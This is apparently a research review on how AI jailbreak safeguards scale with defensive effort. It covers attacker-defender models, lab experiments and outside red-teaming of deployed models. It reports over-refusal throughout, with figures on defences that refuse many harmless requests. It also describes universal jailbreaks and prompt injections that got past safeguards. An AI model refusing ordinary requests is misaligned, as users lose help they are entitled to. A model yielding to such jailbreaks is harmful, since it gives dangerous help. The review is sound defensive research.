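The second term, the "erosion premium", is zero if the defender has invested nothing and grows in proportion to d, because learning to evade a defence is worth more when the target relies on it heavily. More investment by the defender therefore gives the attacker more reason to invest in evasion.

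To illustrate how this affects safety with invented numbers, let q₀ = 0.5, s = 1, h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a/2), and suppose a successful breach is worth ten times what a unit of attack costs. For each level of defence, the attacker chooses the most profitable amount of effort.

| Defence (d) | Attacker's effort (a) | Chance of breach | Chance if effort had stayed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
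| 0 | 0.25 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.09 | 39% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 27% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 14% | 15% |
| 8 | 0 | 10% | 12% |

The first two units of defence lower the chance of a breach by 14 percentage points, compared with 24 if the attacker had not responded. The next two lower it by 11 points, and the two after that by more than 13 because the attacker is giving up. Gains cannot shrink and then grow in Wu and colleagues' game. This pattern also means that slow progress is a poor reason to stop investing, since the attacker may be close to the point where attacking is no longer worthwhile.

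Bono finds the same rise and fall in the attacker's effort when AI erodes defences at a moderate rate. If AI erodes them quickly, attackers stay committed and both sides spend heavily.

The paper also considers a defender with many points of entry to protect. For an AI developer, these might be its chat service, its coding tool and its access for outside programmers. If the defender's capacity to process warnings is fixed and each entry point is monitored in isolation, R at the start of the contest grows in proportion to the number of entry points. Sharing information between them reduces R. For example, if R starts at 0.2 for a single entry point, it starts at 2.0 for ten isolated ones, about 1.05 if they share a tenth of the information, and 0.2 if they share all of it.

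Sharing can also produce a sudden gain. In Bono's model, the attacker chooses between a simple attack on one entry point and a complex attack on several, which is more powerful but leaves traces that a defender can connect. Above a critical level of sharing, the simple attack is more profitable, so the attacker switches. At the critical level the two attacks are equally profitable, so if the complex attack costs more, it must also succeed more often. If a breach is worth 100 and the complex attack costs 20 more, the switch lowers the chance of a breach by 20 percentage points. Safety then plateaus, because a simple attack leaves nothing for further sharing to connect.

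Bono derives this threshold by assuming that complex attacks are profitable without sharing and unprofitable with enough of it. That assumption would need to be tested on real systems. Bono also expects well-funded attackers, such as governments, to change their methods rather than give up.

### Deterring attackers altogether

Majumdar and Chavan's paper includes a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds, about when attacking stops being worthwhile. The defender chooses how fast it discovers vulnerabilities, m, and how fast it repairs them after a break-in, μ. The attacker chooses how hard to search. If the attacker finds a vulnerability first, they earn a steady income from it until the defender repairs it.

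Let θ be the income per unit of time, multiplied by the attacker's productivity in searching and divided by the cost of search effort. If the attacker searches as hard as is profitable, the probability of compromise is

p = 1 − √(mμ/θ) as long as mμ is below θ, and zero from then on.

With θ = 4 and μ = 1, raising m from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 lowers p from 50% to 29%, 13% and zero. Doubling both m and μ from 1 to 2 also lowers p to zero, so a balanced investment may take fewer resources than putting everything into discovery.

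The return on investment changes abruptly at the threshold, but the probability does not jump. The unit of discovery that takes m from 3 to 4 still lowers p by 13 percentage points, and the next unit has no effect because no risk remains.

Safety would jump only if starting an attack had a fixed cost. In the example, with search cost and productivity both set to 1, the attacker's expected profit before any fixed cost is (2 − √m)². If the fixed cost is 0.25, attackers stay away once m reaches 2.25. At that point p falls from 25% to zero, so a tiny further investment makes the system much safer. Bono's model includes a fixed cost of this kind, but Bono argues that it has fallen almost to zero for AI-assisted attacks. If so, a sudden gain of this kind is becoming less likely.

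A developer may also decide that deterrence isn't worth the investment. Majumdar and Chavan give an example with θ = 4 in which compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time, discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2. The defender's best choice is to stop investing while one opportunity in three still ends in compromise, so safety plateaus at that level.

The success rate of attacks can stay flat while harm falls. In one of their comparisons, a defender who could invest in faster repair and one who could invest only in discovery both had a 58% probability of compromise. But the first was expected to spend less than half as long in a compromised state, 0.25 units of time against 0.58.

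That benefit depends on the attacker needing continued access. A criminal who resells access to a jailbroken model loses income as soon as the developer repairs it. But someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one answer, so fast repair would do little to deter them and would not undo the harm. The parameters are also illustrative, so the model can be used to explain why a threshold might exist, but not to estimate how close any developer is to one.

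### When both sides invest more

Defensive effort rarely grows while everything else stands still. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software, there are N vulnerabilities, and each unit of effort finds one on average. The attacker makes A units of effort, the defender makes D, and what one side finds tells us nothing about what the other finds. The attacker can use any vulnerability that the defender has not also found. The expected number is

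E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first factor is how many vulnerabilities the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The table assumes ten vulnerabilities.

| Defender's effort | Usable vulnerabilities if the attacker matches it | Usable vulnerabilities if the attacker's effort stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
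| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides' efforts grow together, the attacker does better up to the halfway point and worse after it. At first the two sides rarely find the same vulnerabilities, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found so many that few are known only to the attacker. Against an attacker whose effort stays the same, every unit of defence is equally useful. A developer whose safety record is getting worse may therefore still be spending its money well, because the record would be even worse without that spending.

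Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the same pattern should appear wherever four conditions hold. First, the defender can stop attacks at a weak point by fully covering it. Second, enough investment covers every weak point. Third, with less investment, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attacker's overall success depends on success at individual points.

Missile defence is probably an example of what happens when the second condition fails. If the defender fires two interceptors at every missile and each has a 90% chance of hitting, 1% of missiles get through. That is one missile out of 100 but ten out of 1,000, so growth on both sides favours the attacker indefinitely. The same arithmetic applies to independent filters, except that filters aren't used up. A developer facing ten times as many automated attacks could keep the number of successful attacks constant by adding one more independent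 filter that misses 10% of them, but couldn't do so if the filters shared a blind spot.

For language models, the first two conditions are doubtful. Developers may know about a jailbreak but be unable to stop it without refusing harmless requests, and there may be too many jailbreaks to find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new vulnerabilities appear while the two sides search. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that real systems keep changing and that repairs can introduce new faults. They add that many organisations invest so little in defence that they may never reach the level where further growth helps them. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Developers who run their own models have an advantage here because they can update safeguards for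 all users at once.

### What to measure

The most informative single record would be how many hours red-teamers of constant skill need to find each new jailbreak as the developer fixes the old ones. If that time grows in proportion to total testing, the fault-finding model with a wide spread of faults fits, and safety is still improving. If it stops growing, the system may have many rare faults, or new faults may be appearing as fast as developers remove old ones. Testing an unchanged copy of the system alongside the updated one would help distinguish between these explanations.

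For layered safeguards, the key number is the share of attacks that a filter misses out of those that got past the other filters. Developers can measure this share directly if they run every filter on every test attack instead of stopping at the first filter that blocks it.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal growth in attack and defence starts to favour defence once the defender has found half of all the jailbreaks. A developer can estimate its share by checking how many of the jailbreaks reported by outsiders it already knew. If outsiders report 40 and it already knew 20 of them, it has found roughly half. This estimate is probably too high, because everybody tends to find the easy jailbreaks first.

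Bono's model and the Stackelberg game both depend on how attackers react, which a fixed list of attacks can't show. Measuring those reactions requires knowing how much time and money attackers spend before and after a new safeguard appears, how many give up, and how many switch to another model or method. Developers can see some of this in their account records, but an attacker who has left looks much like one who has learned to avoid detection.

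Majumdar and Chavan recommend tracking over time whether discoveries lead to effective repairs, whether those repairs also stop related attacks, and how often later updates bring old failures back. The time from discovery to repair is also worth recording, since it can fall while the success rate of attacks stays the same.

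## Laboratory experiments with more training, computing and filtering

The models above predict safety curves of several shapes. In a laboratory, researchers can test which shape occurs by increasing defensive effort while keeping the attack method the same.

Most of these experiments use small open models, which anyone can download, and test one defence at a time against attack methods chosen in advance. Using small models and single defences may make protection look weaker than it is in a large commercial system with several safeguards. Choosing the attacks in advance can make protection look stronger than it is. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) notes that adaptive attacks have got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original tests had reported almost no failures.

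### Training a model against attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, add the attacked examples and the correct answers to its training data, and repeat. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection this provides. They used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Most tasks were two-way judgements, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. An attack succeeded if the model judged a text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so there is little ambiguity about what counts as a failure.

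Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on a task about word length, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers generated 200 new attacked examples and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some normal. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The later rounds lowered the rate by fewer percentage points, but they raised the average number of tries an attacker needed per success from about five to more than 20. Accuracy on normal texts usually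 stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall, because each round used more. A large model is therefore easier to defend when skilled red-teamers have to find each attack by hand, while a small model is easier to defend when software generates the attacks and computing power is the main constraint.

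Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' spending. They worked out how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, A, after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. With both amounts on logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line, so

A ≈ c · Dˢ,

where c is a constant and s is the slope of the line. For every model size they tested, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple its spending to double the attacker's. Returns therefore diminish even when measured in cost to break, and attack success rises if both sides double their spending. But a curve of this kind never goes flat, since every doubling of D multiplies A by the same factor.

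The slope doesn't determine which side can sustain the computing it needs. Attackers in this experiment needed new computing for each text they attacked, while the defender trained the model only once. A universal jailbreak would remove the defender's advantage. Larger models also had higher lines, meaning that attackers needed more computing to overcome the same amount of training computing. If that trend continued, Howe and colleagues suggest, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing than defending it.

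### When the attack changes

Developers can't train against every attack, so it matters whether training against one attack also protects against others. Howe and colleagues found that training against their strongest attack also protected models of every size against a weaker one, with no sign of a plateau. Training against a crude random attack gave much less protection against the strong attack. It lowered that attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped large models even less.

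They then tested the models, which had trained on attacks at the end of the text, with attacks placed elsewhere. When the attack came slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or levelled off. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, and further rounds of training made almost no difference. In terms of Wu and colleagues' game, the transfer from attacks at the end to attacks at the beginning was close to zero, so more training of the same kind would have added little protection.

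Transfer can even be negative, which that game rules out. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety, in which developers reward a model for safe behaviour. They used three automated attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request.

| Type of attack | Success before safety training | Success after |
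|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internal calculations | 36% | 67% |
| Rewrites the request after each failure | 98% | 75% |
| Uses ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

The safety training used attacks written in ordinary language. It helped against the rewriting attack, which also uses ordinary language, but made little difference against the template attack. It left the model much more exposed to the first attack, which produces odd strings of text. The effect also varied with the type of harm. Against the template attack, the safety-trained model yielded more harmful answers per unit of computing power on cybercrime and illegal activities than the original did, although its overall average was better. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some harms much more thoroughly than others.

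An average over all attacks and harms could easily have shown a plateau here, hiding one large improvement and one large deterioration. The three success rates, for example, add up to 220 percentage points before safety training and 225 after.

### Later training that weakens safeguards

Ehghaghi and colleagues mainly aimed to measure attacks by computing power instead of by number of tries, since one step of one attack can take many times as much computation as a step of another. They plot how the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded rises with the average computation used, and find how much computation the attack needs to reach 50%. An AI model graded the answers, which introduces some error.

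They applied this method to Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths problems.

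| Training stage | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Attack using internal calculations | Computation for the template attack to reach 50% (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| SFT | 50% | 42% | 31% | 52 |
| DPO | 67% | 75% | 52% | 41 |
| RLVR | 90% | 79% | 54% | 26 |

The model was safest after SFT, and each later stage made it less safe. By the end, the template attack succeeded nearly twice as often as after SFT and needed half as much computation to reach a 50% success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding only correct answers did little to reinforce refusals. The Tulu 3 developers also found that safety declined after the later stages.

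The later stages were mostly meant to make the model more useful, so this isn't evidence of diminishing returns to defensive effort. But it suggests how the stall Anderson describes in ordinary software could arise in a language model. If a developer repaired the damage after every such stage, safety would stay level from one release to the next.

Measuring the computation an attack needs can make larger models seem more resistant than they are. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the computation that the attack using internal calculations needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold. But this attack runs the target model repeatedly, and a model about 15 times larger takes about 15 times more computation to run, so most of the increase reflects the model's size rather than its resistance. The template attack succeeded 99% of the time on the smallest model and 94% on the largest.

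### More capable attackers and targets

The experiments so far mostly kept the attacker's ability fixed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the ability of both attackers and targets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, including leading commercial models, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker ran up to four automated attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each, and a separate AI model graded the answers. The researchers measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics.

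Better exam scores went with more successful attacks, and scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. What mattered for a given target was the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues define it with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

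logit(success rate) = k · gap + b.

Across most targets, the median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which produce an S-shaped curve. When the attacker and target are equally able, the attack succeeds on about 31% of requests. If a human red-teamer performs like a model that scores 89.8%, as Panfilov and colleagues assume, the formula predicts 64% success against a target that scores 80% and 11% against one that scores 95%.

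On this account, language models should become safer as they become more capable, even with no extra defensive effort, as long as the attacker stays the same. But a model that is already deployed should become less safe if its safeguards stay the same while better open models make its attackers stronger.

The forecast for humans is the weakest part because an exam doesn't measure how people share successful tricks. The result on ability also conflicts with the UK AI Security Institute's, which showed almost no relationship between models' ability and their resistance to attack. Here, ability accounted for 83% of the differences between targets (R² = 0.83). One likely reason is that most of the commercial targets here were more capable than every attacker, while the Institute relied on human experts. Another is that the 83% leaves out four of Meta's early Llama models, which were much harder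 to break than their ability would suggest. Special safety work seems to have mattered most for those models, so leaving them out makes ability look more important than it is.

### More time to think

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer as a defence. This uses more computing power and delays the answer, but it requires no new training or knowledge of the attack.

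*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tested whether more thinking time made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. Where the right behaviour was unambiguous, such as solving a maths problem while ignoring planted text, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as thinking time grew. Prompt injections on web pages also failed almost completely in most settings once the model had enough time. But more thinking made little difference when an automated attacker could rephrase requests for harmful help. The attacker often found a wording that the model's rules arguably allowed, and thinking longer could not resolve the ambiguity in those rules.

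Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of thinking it was using. After they found 20 successful prompts at each level, the researchers tried every prompt on the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

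The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the most thinking is safer than the least, but it is too small to show the shape of the curve in between. The first measure seems to plateau from level 2 to level 4 and then jump, and the second seems to plateau from level 3 onwards, but neither pattern is reliable. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an average based on 20 successes has a standard error of more than a fifth of its value, so chance could explain the first measure's jump from 15.9 to 22.6. On the second measure, the percentages from level 3 to level 5 differ by only one or two prompts out of 80.

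Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models and varied the limit on thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Refusal rates for plainly worded harmful requests stayed roughly the same as the limit rose, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% of them at every limit.

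The results reverse if an attacker can read the reasoning and failures in it also count. The share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of the injected instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning limit rose. A model that reasons longer has more chances to write something it shouldn't. The harm depends on the attack, since reasoning that reveals a password does damage at once, but reasoning that only mentions an injected instruction may not.

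In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) suggest that the curve on harmful requests is flat because whether a model refuses is largely settled before it starts thinking. In four open models, a simple statistical test of the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether it would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning thinking on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

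Extra reasoning helps more when the model has something to work out. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests that imply a harmful aim without stating it. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 27.0% at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. A response counted as safe unless an AI grader gave it the top score for harmful help. Fu and colleagues describe these gains as diminishing, and in percentage points they are. With short inputs, safety rose from 72% to 91% to 92%, and with very long ones it rose from 12% to 40% to 63%. Moving from medium to high effort therefore added almost nothing on short inputs but 23 points on very long ones.

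The choice of scale matters here too. For the smaller GPT-oss-20b, Fu and colleagues also report the average length of the reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Average length (characters) | Unsafe responses | Average tries per unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 93% | 1.1 |
| Medium | 1,949 | 40% | 2.5 |
| High | 3,884 | 24% | 4.2 |

Going from low to medium effort cut the rate of unsafe responses by 32 percentage points per thousand extra characters, while going from medium to high cut it by only eight. But measured in tries, the return was the same in both steps, at about 0.9 additional tries per thousand extra characters.

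When more thinking time stops helping, another kind of effort may restart progress. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, start from an OpenAI result on images altered to mislead the model. The attack success rate was 46%, and the maximum thinking time lowered it only to 39%. They argue that a model can't reason well about an image it has misread. They took an open model that gained little from longer reasoning, trained its image-reading component on altered images, and found that longer reasoning then helped considerably. *Saffron-1* (2025) reports something similar for defences that use extra computing power to search for a safer answer. Older methods levelled off as computing power increased, while the new one kept lowering the attack success rate. In both cases, the plateau came from the method used and was not a hard limit.

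### What defences cost users

Ri and colleagues also measured how nine published defences affect the four open models, testing 36 combinations in all. Six of the defences retrain the model, and three add safety reminders or checks while it reasons. Many of the combinations reduced harmful answers, some by more than half, but none of the 36 reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Some reduced these refusals but increased harmful answers. For example, one form of safety training cut GPT-oss-20b's refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its rate of harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%.

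Other experiments show similar drawbacks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training on attacks selected for their difficulty, and Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model. The tests differ, so the rows below are not comparable with each other.

| Experiment | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
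| *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, model with 8 billion parameters | 11.5% → 2.1–3.1% | 20–22% → 74–84% |
| Fu and colleagues, first version | 65.8% → 17.7% | 1.6% → 41.2% |
| Fu and colleagues, second version | 65.8% → 45.0% | 1.6% → 36.4% |
| Ri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with one form of training | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |

Some of these harmless requests were deliberately written to resemble attacks, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. But in the first experiment, refusals of plain harmless requests still rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%, far more than a commercial developer could accept.

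Part of the problem is that a model may learn to refuse whenever it sees certain words or phrases if they appear mostly in training examples that end in a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes adding harmless training examples that contain the same triggers. On one test, this cut attack success from 84.6% to 9.7% and caused much less over-refusal than general-purpose harmless examples did. Less closely matched examples made the model even safer, but it also refused more. Better data can therefore reduce the trade-off between safety and over-refusal without eliminating it.

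Defences also affect the quality of answers and the cost of producing them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* compares 11 add-on defences on six small open models. The table shows the results for one of these models, Mistral-7B. The third column shows how often the model fully refused ordinary questions from real users, and the last shows its scores on school-level maths problems.

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary questions refused | Maths score |
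|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Block statistically unusual text | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% |
| Check the answer with a second model | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Run several altered copies of the request | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% |
| Analyse the user's intention first | 14.0% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Examine the request for harm first | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% |

The two defences that greatly improved safety left the model almost unable to do maths. Checking answers with a second model reduced the score on legal questions from 24% to 9%, though it appears to have few drawbacks on the other measures. Running several copies of each request added the most delay and energy use. On a Llama model, it increased both by more than 400%, while the share of unsafe requests accepted fell only from 7.5% to 7.0%.

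That comparison is somewhat unfair to the resource-intensive method, which is designed to disrupt jailbreaks, because the unsafe requests were plain questions. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* recommends blocking unusual text by default in general-purpose assistants because this keeps answers accurate and uses few resources. That advice is also hard to reconcile with the paper's data. The filter refused more than 40% of ordinary questions on all six models and only slightly changed how many unsafe requests they accepted, so a developer would probably be better off without it.

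### Why a developer might stop early

With drawbacks like these, a sensible developer will usually stop adding protection while more is still available. Suppose, for example, that a filter has increasingly strict settings. With the filter off, 1,600 attacks a month succeed. Each stricter setting halves that number but wrongly blocks another 15,000 harmless requests. The developer considers one successful attack as bad as 100 wrongly blocked requests.

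| Setting | Attacks that still succeed | Attacks prevented by this step | Value of preventing them, in blocked requests | Extra harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The first three steps are worth their cost and the fourth is not, so the developer stops at setting 3, with 200 attacks a month still succeeding. In general, if a step prevents ΔA attacks and blocks ΔR more harmless requests, and one attack is as bad as w blocked requests, the step is worth taking as long as

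w · ΔA > ΔR.

The right-hand side can also include running costs and lower-quality answers. The filter has no plateau, because every setting halves the number of successful attacks and so doubles the effort an attacker needs. From outside, though, safety would appear to have reached a limit at 200 attacks.

The developer's stopping point depends heavily on w. If one attack were as bad as 1,000 blocked requests, the developer would continue to setting 6, and only 25 attacks a month would succeed. A company might therefore protect much more strictly against biological weapons than against insults. The stopping point may also be wrong for everyone else, because a company that counts only its own losses will use too low a value of w. A refused customer may leave, which costs the developer money, whereas the victims of a successful attack are often strangers to whom the developer owes nothing.

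Research that reduces over-refusal can make a system safer even if it doesn't help the filter catch more attacks. If each step blocked only 7,500 harmless requests instead of 15,000, the fourth step would become worthwhile. Successful attacks would fall from 200 to 100, and wrongly blocked requests from 45,000 to 30,000. But a developer under commercial pressure could stay at setting 3 and use the improvement only to reduce refusals, which would leave measured safety unchanged.

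Llama's history may be an example of such a choice. Three of the four unusually robust models in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment belong to the Llama 2 generation, which had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models were only as robust as their ability would predict. Meta already knew how to build a model that was harder to break, so a technical limit can't explain the decline. Panfilov and colleagues have no direct evidence of Meta's reasons, but a decision to annoy fewer users would fit.

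## Outside tests of deployed models

Outside testers attack finished commercial systems. Unlike the researchers in the laboratory experiments, they can't control how much defensive effort goes into each system, and they rarely know how much did. Their results are good evidence of how well real products resist attack, but weaker evidence of how much safer more effort would make them.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

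The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and its red-teamers have found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems reliably give forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The increase in expert time described earlier, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours for biological misuse, comes from two systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. In that time, several companies added new safety training and real-time monitoring, and fixed reported jailbreaks faster. The increase is good evidence that safeguards can improve a lot in a short time, but two systems are too few to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

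The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. The 10 minutes went into finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours went into inventing a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, the older system might have lasted much longer. The Institute doesn't name the systems either, so they may come from different companies, and some of the increase could reflect differences between those companies rather than changes in safeguards over time.

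How long a jailbreak takes depends on the attacker as well as the defence. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, who often have help from the developer. When they tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and switch off some safeguards to examine others separately.

The red team has also developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, according to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the Institute (AISI). In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If the same team takes as long to break this year's system as last year's, the safeguards have probably improved, because the team now has better tools. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and thinks developers are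 still a long way from stopping determined attackers.

### Protection by domain, provider and access

The Institute's other comparisons show that protection at any one time is very uneven. The table combines figures from its report and from Davies.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
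| One system, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent systems from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

A tenfold difference can therefore exist between companies at the same point in time. The gap between kinds of misuse within a single system is even larger, because some filters cover only one kind. Even within one kind, the Institute found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

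Protection also depends on how people access a model. If anyone can download it, attackers can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off its filters, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. The Institute has seen much less progress in protecting these open models.

This unevenness makes it easy to find a plateau or to miss one. The Institute says that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and kinds of misuse examined. Someone who tracked only insults and fraud could report no change during the months when biology safeguards improved fortyfold.

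The gap within one system also suggests that the weaker domains don't reflect a general technical limit, since the developer already had methods that worked much better in biology. But those methods may block more harmless requests in other domains. The Institute points out that misuse is easier to block in areas with few harmless uses. A filter that stops most questions about software faults would hinder a large share of programmers, far more people than the small number of scientists hindered by a similar filter on questions about enhancing viruses.

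### Ability and effort

Part of the Institute's evidence that effort matters more than ability comes from the Agent Security Challenge. In this public competition, which the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, people tried to break models in many different situations. The Institute measured how often a selection of the attacks succeeded against each model and compared this with the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This comparison produced the R² of 0.097 mentioned earlier, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, and Davies says that more capable models did tend to be slightly more robust.

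A weak link with ability doesn't show that effort explains the differences between models. The comparison includes no measure of effort, such as staff numbers or spending, so the Institute's view rests on what it has seen companies do while working with them. This evidence is useful because the Institute has seen several companies' safeguards from the inside, but outsiders can't check it.

Davies concludes that investment matters more than ability, because ability had only a modest effect in the competition, while attack time increased fortyfold in the other test. But the two results are hard to compare because the competition measured success rates and the other test measured hours. Even a fortyfold improvement in the success rate, such as a fall from 4% to 0.1%, would look small because it is a drop of only 3.9 percentage points.

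Newer Gray Swan data show no sign of levelling off. The company compiled 1,810 prompt injections from its competitions in early 2026 and ran them against two OpenAI models released about two months apart. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). However, these attacks all predate Astra's release, so the result shows only that Astra resists existing attacks better. People attacking Astra directly might have found new ones.

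### OpenAI's models in 2026

The Institute's tests of OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards in 2026 come closest to showing a plateau. Its red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, The Decoder reported. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version was any better.

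Over several rounds of testing on the next model, GPT-5.6, the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI worked to block each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, "often developed within hours". Some of these jailbreaks got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently with no loss of skill. Despite OpenAI's repairs, the Institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

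OpenAI tightened its safeguards between the two models, and estimated that they blocked about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity on GPT-5.6 Sol than on earlier models. Experts still needed only hours to get past the safeguards.

Calling this a plateau would be premature, partly because "within hours" is vague. If the jailbreaks took two hours, protection had weakened since GPT-5.5, and if they took 20, it had more than tripled. The testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. An expert can use this feedback to learn from every failure, while an ordinary attacker sees only a refusal. Their earlier work on GPT-5.5 may also have helped the testers.

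The repeated rounds fit the explanation that attackers adapt. Each repair dealt with the jailbreaks the Institute had reported, and the Institute then found others. Recording the hours spent finding each jailbreak, as recommended earlier, would show whether successive repairs were making jailbreaks harder to find.

The results for GPT-6 Astra look much better. Four private red-teaming organisations tested it before its release in September 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Two months earlier, four private organisations had reported weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI needed to fix before launch.

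However, the criteria had changed. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak passed the first check if it produced forbidden answers to several test requests. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and then whether the model kept its skills while giving that help. Some findings from July might not have counted in September. OpenAI's account of the Astra jailbreak tests also doesn't mention the Institute, whose experts had broken the earlier models, so there is no figure in hours to compare with theirs.

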